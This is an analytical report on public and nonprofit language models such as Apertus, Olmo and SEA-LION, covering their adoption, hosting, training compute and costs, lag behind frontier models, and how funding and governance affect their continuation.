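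SEA-LION may reach far more people than its download count suggests. GoTo, the Indonesian company behind the Gojek and GoPay apps, built its own models on SEA-LION and put them into Dira, a voice assistant. Google, whose models the SEA-LION team builds on, reported that 38 million monthly GoPay users had access to Dira when it counted only about 14,000 downloads of SEA-LION. Many of those users may never have used Dira, though. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, also names the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, as a user of the national models.

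These cases show why a model's share of downloads can understate its use in government offices. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that a large installation can count as a single download if the user then relies on its own copy. Suppose Ticino's 100 testers each translate ten documents a day for 250 working days. They would produce 250,000 translations a year, perhaps from one download, while an automatic test that fetches Qwen every day would add 365 downloads.

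But correcting for this would not raise the public models' share much, because companies also install Qwen and Llama on their own machines. If all 70 known deployments of Apertus were the size of Ticino's test, they would reach 7,000 people. Lavrovsky presumably doesn't know of every deployment, but there would have to be thousands more to raise the share much.

Reach also matters less when a model's task involves few value judgments. Dira takes spoken commands for payments, and Ticino's system translates residence permits. Bajour's newsroom is more relevant because summarising a parliamentary debate involves choosing what to mention, but the model's output reaches readers through journalists.

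### What limits use besides capability

Most people and firms use a model through an app or pay a company to run it, rather than installing it themselves. Research teams rarely offer an app or a hosting service. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues point out in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that the Swiss AI Initiative, AI Singapore and Ai2 all publish models but run no production service.

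Apertus launched with few of the usual ways to access a model. The telecoms company Swisscom sold access to Swiss business customers. But the OSAI Index (2025), which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld created to rate openness, found no commercial provider for it on Hugging Face and no version for Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. vLLM, which many hosts use to run models, began supporting Apertus only weeks before its release.

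Olmo is easier to find, since OpenRouter offers nine Ai2 models. But Opper, a gateway with more than 700 models, offers none of the ten Ai2 releases listed on its *Allen Institute for AI* page. K2 Horizon, the strongest national model, had only one listed provider in October 2026.

Weak demand probably explains some of the limited hosting. Few customers request weaker models, so hosts have little reason to reserve expensive chips for them. This makes it hard to separate the effects of capability and hosting on use. Still, GoTo's use of SEA-LION suggests that distribution matters independently of capability, because a modest model reached a large audience once GoTo put it into an app that people already had.

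Software is another obstacle to adoption. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip thinks the components used with Apertus, such as search software, still need adjusting to work well with it. Infrequent updates also limit use. Almost eleven months passed between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, and version 2.0 is due in 2027. Hugging Face finds that organisations that stop improving their models lose share quickly, while successive releases kept DeepSeek competitive.

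Apertus has no consumer app of its own either. Lavrovsky describes it as a foundation for others to adapt rather than a finished product. The closest thing to an app is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot built on Apertus in seven weeks by Current AI, an international partnership that wants to create a public alternative to commercial AI. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting, and it shows them how much time and energy they have used. The Swiss project is also looking for uses through Hack Apertus, a series of programming events that runs until May 2027.

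### Public AI's hosting service

Public AI, a nonprofit project, runs public models for people who cannot run them on their own. Its Inference Utility ("inference" means running a trained model) opened in September 2025 with Apertus, offering a chat website for the public and an API for developers. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electricity utility and says national supercomputing centres are not set up to answer public requests around the clock. Public AI instead combines partners' machines, including those of the Swiss supercomputing centre, Amazon's cloud business, AI Singapore, and research centres in Germany and Australia.

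Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week. Jourdan and colleagues, one of whom founded Public AI, later put use at "thousands of active users daily". If that means 10,000 users a day, and they are different people every day, Public AI would have 300,000 users a month, or 0.03% of the Gemini app's billion. The real figure must be lower, because some people come back.

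Public AI also affects how its models behave through system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. It has separate prompts for Switzerland and Singapore, and it invites each community to decide what its prompt should contain. Writing a prompt costs much less than training a model, but it is a weaker way to set rules because the underlying model stays the same. Public AI also uses an Amazon filter that blocks prohibited topics. When someone chats with Apertus there, the Swiss charter, a national prompt and the filter all affect the answers.

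Public AI seems to offer fewer models than it did at launch, when it had both Apertus and SEA-LION and hoped to add partners in Spain and Canada. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* listed only the smaller Apertus, at 11 cents per million tokens. The chat website may offer more models than Artificial Analysis tracks, but developers who want the larger Apertus have few providers to choose from.

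### Individual adapters and self-governing communities

Download figures from Longpre and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that companies' share of downloads on Hugging Face fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose to 39%, overtaking the companies. Accounts that Hugging Face classes as "community" had 9.6%, universities 9.2% and nonprofits 5.4%.

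Most of these individuals, though, adapt or repackage models that others trained. The most downloaded model on Longpre and colleagues' all-time list, adetailer, comes from an individual, but it has nothing to do with chatbot values. It finds faces and hands in generated images so that other software can redraw them. The "community" accounts also include repackagers. Three such repackagers, which convert models for particular programs, had more than 22% of the downloads of recent models.

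The combined figure for universities and nonprofits, 14.6%, is also far above the 1% calculated for Ai2 and Apertus. Most of the difference probably arises because Longpre and colleagues count every kind of model, not only those that generate text.

Some individuals change what a model will say, for example by training it to stop refusing requests. They can set the rules for their own version without anyone's permission, which self-governance requires, but each decides alone. In a self-governing community, members can also propose, dispute and change the rules. Download counts do not distinguish these individuals from self-governing communities, and both are rare compared with people who only make a model smaller.

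Even the main public models fall short of community governance. Ai2's staff make the decisions about Olmo, and university researchers make them for Apertus. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that the Apertus scientists kept the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions because they wanted to keep control of decisions about their own work. The Swiss team says it plans to revise the Apertus charter through a democratic process with broader participation. For now, the employees of Ticino's migration office have no more formal say over that charter than over OpenAI's Model Spec, although their canton can retrain its own copy of Apertus.

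## What training costs and how much of the lag it explains

Apertus was trained with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. That gap explains about one year of Apertus's lag, which was probably two years in total. Compute is unlikely to explain the rest, because Kimi K2.5 was trained with slightly less than Apertus and lagged by less than six months. The other year seems to come mostly from weak post-training and too little testing before the final run.

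### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them, which gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its run took about

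6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added up the operations in each part of the model instead and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, so the rule is about 7% too low here.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 5.5 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining and two further stages of 100 billion tokens each. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, that comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of Apertus's total.

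For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32.6 billion per token, according to Glenn Lockwood's page *Kimi K2.5*, so using the full count would make the estimated number of operations 32 times too high. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would correspond to about 30 trillion tokens.

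OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 or of its training data. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It labels this estimate "speculative" and its estimate for Kimi "likely".

### What the runs cost

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 32B at $2.75 million. The run occupied a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 56 days, and they assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

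56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This includes post-training and time lost to crashes, but not salaries or the research behind the recipe. It also leaves out the 21 extra days on 224 chips used to produce Olmo 3.1, which would add about $0.23 million at the same price.

When a company doesn't publish its chip hours, one can estimate them from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

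cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With those values, the model cost between $7 million and $33 million. Apertus's main run used about six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed, but the Swiss team used a public supercomputer instead of renting chips.

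These are small sums for a large AI company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend Olmo 3's $2.75 million in about 36 minutes, although much of its spending goes to serving customers.

A bigger obstacle for the Swiss team is the size of the supercomputer it uses. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) says that the 70B model used 4,096 of its 11,000 chips for three months. A run the size of GPT-5's would take the whole machine almost a year, and other Swiss scientists need it too.

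### From compute to months

A simple model converts a compute deficit into a lag using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A team whose methods are twice as efficient needs half as much training compute to reach the same effective compute.

The effective compute of frontier models grows every year, because the runs get bigger and the methods get better. Suppose it multiplies by g each year. Then t years ago it was gᵗ times smaller than it is now. If a public team uses today's methods with a tenth of the frontier's compute, its model should be about as good as frontier models were when gᵗ was 10. Solving for t gives

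lag in years = ln(frontier compute ÷ own compute) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly growth in efficiency.

Epoch AI's figures imply that g is around ten. In November 2026, it estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. This is only a rough guide to the growth of training runs, since the money also pays for serving customers and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year. Multiplying spending growth by this efficiency gain gives a g of 8.5 for OpenAI and 11 for Anthropic.

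The table applies the formula with g = 10 and GPT-5 as the frontier model.

| Model | Operations | GPT-5's compute as a multiple of the model's | Predicted lag (months) | Measured lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 60 | 21 | 27 at most |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 | 12 | about 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 | 13 | 5.7 |

The formula's estimate is about half of Apertus's lag and more than twice Kimi K2.5's. The formula also puts Olmo 3.1 further behind than Apertus, though Olmo 3.1 scored nearly twice as high on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index.

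The predicted lag is uncertain partly because its inputs are. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. With compute growing fourfold a year, that puts Apertus's predicted lag between 9 and 14 months. The choice of frontier model matters more. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 80 times Apertus's compute. Measured against Grok 4, the predicted lag is 23 months, which would explain nearly all of Apertus's lag. But Grok 4 scored lower on the ECI than both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, despite using 86 times Kimi's compute, so it is a poor guide to how much capability to expect from a given amount of compute.

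### How fast a follower can catch up

The growth rate for efficiency may also be wrong for teams that follow the frontier. Several estimates are roughly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists Epoch AI's figure, a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues' study of the falling prices of open models.

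*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, comes to a very different result. For each capability level, it finds the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach that level and measures how fast this minimum falls. The weighted average is a 60-fold drop each year, or a halving every two months. The exact number deserves little trust because the author chose the weights subjectively and the capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis index.

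Kimi K2.5 fits the faster rate better. It was trained with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. A model with that much compute should have matched GPT-5 about 2.3 years after its release if efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, or seven months after if it grew 60-fold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points below it. Olmo 3 also fits the faster rate better. It came out about seven months after Qwen3 32B, and Ettinger and colleagues report that it came close to that model on their tests with about a sixth of the training tokens. At the slower rate, that should have taken nearly two years.

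Under the faster rate, compute explains even less of Apertus's lag, about five of the 24 months. So in practice a follower can do much better than the standard formula predicts, though Apertus did worse.

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the Swiss run's two-year lag means a hundredfold deficit. Its smaller size accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of ten has to come from getting less out of each operation, which at Epoch AI's standard rate of algorithmic progress corresponds to methods about two years out of date.

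### Post-training

Apertus's methods were most clearly out of date in post-training. Since late 2024, the strongest models have learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a program can check the answers. Apertus 1.0 had no such training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list it as future work, and Schlag promises in slides to use it at scale for version 1.5.

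Ettinger and colleagues tested Apertus, Olmo 3 and its predecessor OLMo 2 before and after post-training. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture, so comparing them shows how much the training recipe matters.

| Test (scores in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 / 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before post-training | 39.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
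| Programming, before post-training | 23.3 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), after | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems), after | 9.7 | 10.6 | 83.3 |

Before post-training, Olmo 3 scored 8 points higher than OLMo 2 in mathematics. After post-training, it solved 78% of the problems in a hard competition, while OLMo 2 solved almost none. Some of that improvement began in pretraining, because the last stages of Olmo 3's pretraining already included worked reasoning. The gain is also narrower than it looks from the table, since Olmo 3.1 scored 31% on PopQA, a test of recalling obscure facts, and OLMo 2 scored 37%.

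Post-training needed little computing and took 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues say theory offers little guidance for this work, so they had to run each stage several times with different settings. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

Apertus 1.5 should show how much this matters. Swiss AI continued pretraining the 70B model for another 2 trillion tokens and added a thinking mode, according to its *Apertus v1.5 8B* model page. The extra tokens increase compute by 13%, which should cut the lag by about three weeks under the formula. Any larger improvement must have come from post-training or better data, but the benchmark results are due in a later technical report.

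### Experiments before the final run

The cost of a final training run excludes the research needed to decide what to run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |
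| MiniMax | $141 million | late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video model is excluded. By these ratios, a lab developing a model like Olmo 3 from scratch would need $12 million to $29 million of compute, four to ten times the published cost.

The share was different for Apertus, whose main run used about 6 million of the project's 10 million or more chip-hours, or roughly 60%. This share is based on hours rather than dollars, and the total may leave out some earlier experiments, but the difference is large.

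A high share can be a good sign. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. They find the evidence inconclusive, since MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai doesn't.

The Apertus team's own account suggests that it tested too little. The learning rate controls how much a model's parameters change at each step. Lowering it at the end of a run usually brings a clear improvement, but the 70B model barely improved. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they had set the rate too low from the start, and say that a tight schedule kept them from trying more values at full scale. They also considered a design like Kimi's, which uses only part of the model for each token, but could not test it well enough in time.

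The team tested most design choices by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 1/7,000 of the compute of the main run. The team found changes that let a slightly larger model learn as much from 30% to 40% fewer tokens. But the tests could not show which learning rate suits a model almost 50 times the size of the test model.

Some experiments also fail late. While training the 8B model, the team switched to a less precise number format that made the run 26% faster. After 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to the old format. The failed experiment used only about 2% of the run. A laboratory with more spare compute can absorb many such failures.

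There is less evidence on staff. The Apertus report lists about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team, and the Olmo 3 report lists about 70, including 30 core contributors. Headcount therefore does not explain why Olmo did better on less compute. Experience might explain it, because Olmo 3 built on OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.0 was the Swiss team's first release, but we can't tell from author lists how much that helped.

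### Data that public teams leave out

Public teams often exclude text that companies may use. The Swiss team left out pages from websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies collected years before the block. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on a collection of educational web pages, one with the blocked sites included and one without them. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Across ten general tests, the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%. The researchers think the scores are close because other websites republish much of what the blocked ones contain.

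The restricted model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims. In a separate experiment, adding the blocked medical sites late in training improved medical knowledge.

The loss may not be as close to zero as it appears. The unrestricted model scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, which leaves little room to detect a loss in knowledge. Three of the researchers also led Apertus and had an interest in the result. The experiment covers only websites that opted out. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of illegal material, and the experiment cannot measure what a public team loses by not having it.

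Even so, Apertus's choice of data probably mattered more to the gap in mathematics than blocked websites, which are unlikely to explain it. Code made up less than 3% of its first 5 trillion training tokens, and mathematics less than half a percent. By the formula, training on the 40% of Apertus's data in languages other than English would account for less than three months of lag, even if that data had taught the model nothing that English-language tests measure. The true figure must be lower, since a model can learn some general knowledge in any language.

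### Learning from stronger models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a company benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. If the exchanges average 2,000 tokens, that is 26 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of Apertus's pretraining data. Such data can teach a model how a strong one works through a problem, which ordinary web pages rarely show.

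Distillation may partly explain why followers catch up so quickly. Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations do not include the compute used to train any model it learned from. How much distillation contributed is unclear. Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that this could come from AI-written text on the web. Followers also learn from published papers and from knowing that something is possible.

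Public teams can use model-written data too, and Olmo 3's post-training set includes synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning. But the Swiss team filtered its post-training data by licence, which left it with less of this material. It plans instead to distil its own models, training small ones on the outputs of a large one. In his slides for Apertus 2.0, Schlag expects this to make training the small models ten times as efficient. It requires a strong large model first, and the slides propose one up to ten times the size of Apertus 1.0 at the same running cost.

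A model ten times the size may not need ten times the compute to train. Equal running cost suggests a design like Kimi's, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. If frontier runs grow fourfold a year, they will be 16 times larger two years after Apertus 1.0. Even with ten times the compute, the team's predicted lag from compute alone would then be about 15 months instead of 12.

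### Starting from an existing model

A team can avoid most of these costs by taking an open-weight model and training it further, as SEA-LION's makers do. Olmo's post-training took nine days on 1,024 chips, according to its published timings, which comes to about $0.44 million at $2 per chip-hour. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 brings the total to about $0.67 million, roughly an eighteenth of the $12 million for Apertus's main run. A team without Ai2's experience would need more attempts, while one that only wants to change how a model handles certain subjects could spend far less.

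The lag of an adapted model is roughly the original's lag at release, plus the time the adaptation takes, minus whatever the extra training gains. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier when it came out. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor added its own reinforcement learning to the model and released the result as Composer 2.5 in May 2026, less than four months after Kimi K2.5 came out. A public project that worked as fast and gained no capability from the extra training would be a little over nine months behind, which is more than a year less than Apertus's lag.

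Cursor used a lot of compute for its version of this approach. Digital Applied attributes a quarter of the total compute to the base model and three quarters to Cursor's own training. Even if Cursor's share was only a quarter, it would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the compute used for all of Olmo 3. But Cursor wanted a model that programs better than Kimi K2.5, and a project that mainly aims to change a model's values can stop training much earlier.

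Adaptation also has drawbacks that compute figures don't reflect. The team cannot know what data the original model learned from. It may also have to start from a model that has already been post-trained. Alibaba, for example, never released the version of Qwen3 32B from before post-training, so anyone who adapts that model has to build on Alibaba's decisions about how it should behave.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

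Small projects can adapt models smaller than Kimi K2.5, which few of them could run. Epoch AI has found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year. In its May 2026 table, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 144.9 on the ECI, while Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model less than seven months earlier, scored 144.7. The margins of error are wide, but the two are clearly close. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card.

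This makes training and distribution easier for a small project. Post-training a model of that size costs about as much as it did for Olmo, and people can run the result themselves, so the project doesn't need a hosting service. But they can also run Qwen for free, so the adapted version has to do something that Qwen doesn't. The canton of Ticino was drawn to Apertus because its training data is known and permitted, and further training can't make that true of an adapted Qwen.

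## Who pays for these models and what happens when funding changes

Foundations, governments and chip companies pay for most noncommercial models, and any of them can stop. The best-documented case is Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit that makes Olmo. Ai2 lost its chief executive and the core of the Olmo team to Microsoft in the spring of 2026, while its main backer was changing how it gives money. Nothing in the reporting on those events suggests that a funder tried to change how Olmo answers questions. A funder can be able to end a model without being able to influence its values, which matters when judging whether Ai2 or the Swiss team is independent.

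### Ai2's funders

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 and funded it through his company Vulcan. His estate took over the funding after his death. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology. Allen left instructions to create this $3.1 billion foundation, which launched publicly in August 2025.

The fund plans to give at least $500 million over four years to bioscience, the environment and AI (Halverson, *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*). The first four recipients it announced all work on medicine or the environment. Its website mentions its support for Ai2 in one sentence, under the heading "AI-for-good" (Fund for Science and Technology, *Focus Areas*).

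Ai2 used to receive an overall budget each year and could decide how much of it to spend on Olmo. Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was moving to a system in which Ai2 submits proposals, and that it would probably favour real-world applications over open foundation models. The fund's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the move to proposals, saying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

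The cost of building models helps explain why a foundation might prefer to fund applications. The fund's plan comes to at least $125 million a year for three fields. In 2025, Nathan Lambert, then at Ai2, estimated that building open American models to rival DeepSeek's would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years, or $50 million to $250 million a year (Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*). Even the low estimate equals 40% of the fund's planned minimum.

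Ai2 has a second large source of money. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, awarded it $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million (Ai2, 2025). The five-year programme, OMAI, is meant to produce fully open models for scientists, and four universities share in it. According to Nvidia, part of its contribution is its own hardware and software, so the $152 million is not all cash.

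Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, whose final run cost $2.75 million, the whole effort would have cost

$2.75 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ $15 million

OMAI averages about $30 million a year, enough for two such efforts. A model that cost ten times as much to develop would use up the entire five-year award. OMAI can therefore fund continued work on a family of mid-sized models, but not models that compete with the frontier.

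### The departures

Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the two had been discussing it for about six months, so the talks began soon after the fund's launch and the OMAI award. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace with the tech giants was the best use of philanthropic money. He also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

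Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired Farhadi, the chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders: Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, Ai2's models for images and video. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten people who had made the move, including the core of the Olmo team. Microsoft confirmed they were working on its Superintelligence team's main mission and on post-training.

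Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its mission was unchanged. The ten people were a small share of a staff of about 200, but they included some who knew how to make Ai2's main language model. Lambert, who ran much of Olmo's post-training, has also left. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that after Olmo 3 "it was clear that some changes were coming" and that he never got another big post-training project started. He still expected Ai2's culture to survive what he called the rebuild, and thought it had plenty of resources for good research.

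It is uncertain how far the fund's new approach caused these departures. GeekWire's sources say that it played a role, and the researchers who left were the ones whose work it would have made harder to fund. But Microsoft was also hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where researchers don't have to apply to a foundation for funding, so Ai2 would probably have lost some of these people anyway. Guaranteed money for 2026 wasn't enough to keep them, so the number of years of funding left is a poor measure of how secure such a project is.

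### What Ai2 has released since

Ai2 appointed Peter Clark, a founding member, as interim chief executive. In May, it switched on a new cluster of Nvidia machines paid for by OMAI. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) also announced that Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned to lead Olmo's research. He said the plans include new model designs, larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning.

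Since then Ai2 has published a lot, much of it outside language modelling. The headlines in its *Newsletter archive* cover a robotics model (June), a model that predicts how objects will move (July), a cancer research partnership (September) and climate modelling (November). Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is funding the climate work with about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for climate projections. That is about two and a half times what Olmo 3's final run cost.

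Ai2's new language models are small. In October, Ai2 released AstaBrief, which has 8 billion parameters and writes scientific reports. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November, presents five models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters for studying how language models learn on modest compute. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published a day later, describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Ai2 has not announced a larger or stronger Olmo to replace Olmo 3.1, which came out in December 2025 and has 32 billion parameters.

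It is too early to conclude that the fund has got the applied institute it wanted. About a year also passed between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. GeekWire reported that when OMAI began, Ai2 expected its first major model about 18 months into the programme, which would be early 2027. In October, Ai2 also released new software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which it would have little reason to build for models the size of Olmicro. If no large Olmo has appeared by the end of 2027, the pessimistic conclusion will look much stronger.

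### Switzerland, France and South Korea

Apertus depends on public institutions instead of a foundation. The ETH Board is funding the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, from 2025 to 2028, and the team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. The universities that make Apertus also have some control over its most important resource, computing power, because ETH Zurich runs the national supercomputing centre.

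But the Apertus team has to share the supercomputer, and Oleg Lavrovsky of the project acknowledged to Swissinfo that there is some debate about how much of the country's public computing Apertus should get. The supercomputer's 11,000 chips provide about 96 million chip-hours a year, and the main run for Apertus 1.0 used 6 million of them, or 6%. A run needing ten times as much would take 62% of a year's capacity, which would give other users, such as climate scientists and physicists, more reason to object. The team hopes that a more efficient design will keep version 2.0 well below that.

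BigScience trained BLOOM with a single grant of computing time, worth an estimated €3 million, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The final run lasted about four months in 2022. The workshop was planned to last about a year, so nobody had to cancel it. Its volunteers, not the French agencies that granted the computing time, wrote an ethical charter and a licence that prohibits certain uses.

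Anyone can still download BLOOM, but the self-governing workshop that could have changed its rules has ended. Users who think the charter needs updating therefore have nobody to ask.

South Korea runs its programme as a competition. The government gives companies chips and data, assesses them roughly every six months and planned to keep eliminating teams until two were left. In January 2026, it dropped two of the original five, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It dropped Naver Cloud partly because the programme required teams to build their own models, and Naver Cloud's used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry's rule covered the origin of a model's components, not what the model should say about politics or religion. Elimination did not end Naver's models, because the company can pay for them itself.

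The table compares these arrangements with Meta's Llama.

| Project | Who can end it | Who sets the model's rules | How long the money is assured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Ai2's board; its funders could end the larger runs | Ai2's staff | Ai2's programmes through 2026; OMAI until about 2030 |
| Apertus | The ETH Board and the two universities | The Swiss research team | ETH Board funding until 2028 |
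| BLOOM | Ended as planned in 2022 | The volunteers, while the workshop lasted | One grant |
| South Korean national models | The government can end its support, but not the companies' own work | The companies | Until the next assessment |
| Llama | Meta | Meta | No commitment |

### Control over survival and control over rules

A sceptic could say that this makes the public models peripheral. If a foundation in Seattle or a board in Switzerland can shut down a model, its maker is not independent, and the maker's charter lasts only as long as the funder is willing to support it.

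This argument confuses control over a model's survival (whether it gets made, updated and hosted) with control over its rules (what it should value). The definition of a self-governing centre concerns only control over rules. Ai2 and the Swiss team meet it, because neither needs a funder's permission to change how its model handles a disputed question. After Ai2's funding changed, its *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) restated Ai2's policy of publishing the data, code and training checkpoints behind its fully open models.

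The two powers can still affect each other, as in the move from annual budgets to proposals. Under a budget, Ai2 could decide to spend a year on post-training. Under proposals, the fund can turn that project down, and researchers who want their next grant will learn not to propose similar work. The fund can therefore influence how much work goes into values without ever mentioning them. Ai2 seems aware of the risk. Its job advertisement *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* lists three tests of a partnership, one of which is whether it "unlocks funding for a roadmap we already want to pursue". But the other two, real-world use and credible outside deployment, sound much like what the fund is expected to favour.

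Funders can also have a more direct say. Jody Allen, Paul Allen's sister, chairs the fund's board and sits on Ai2's, which appoints the chief executive. She is one of several members, and GeekWire reported that the others in 2025 included Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research. This doesn't show that she or any other board member has intervened in Olmo's training, but a board that chooses the chief executive could change the rules.

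Governments are the funders most likely to care what a model says. A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order does not cover research awards like OMAI, but a future award could include a similar condition. The OMAI award to Ai2 is also a cooperative agreement, which federal agencies use when they expect to be closely involved in the work. A government can also threaten to withdraw the money, and five-year federal awards are not entirely safe. In August 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to terminate research grants from the National Institutes of Health.

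The sceptic is right that a funder who controls whether a project survives can use that power to gain control over its rules. However, there is no documented case of this in the four public arrangements described here. The funders' visible influence has been on which projects exist, how large the models are and how they are built.

Corporate open-weight models are no more certain to continue. In July 2024, when Llama was the model most developers adapted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of its generation, in April 2025 and then delayed it. In April 2026, Meta's new superintelligence laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. The thousands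 of developers who had built on Llama had little or no influence over that decision.

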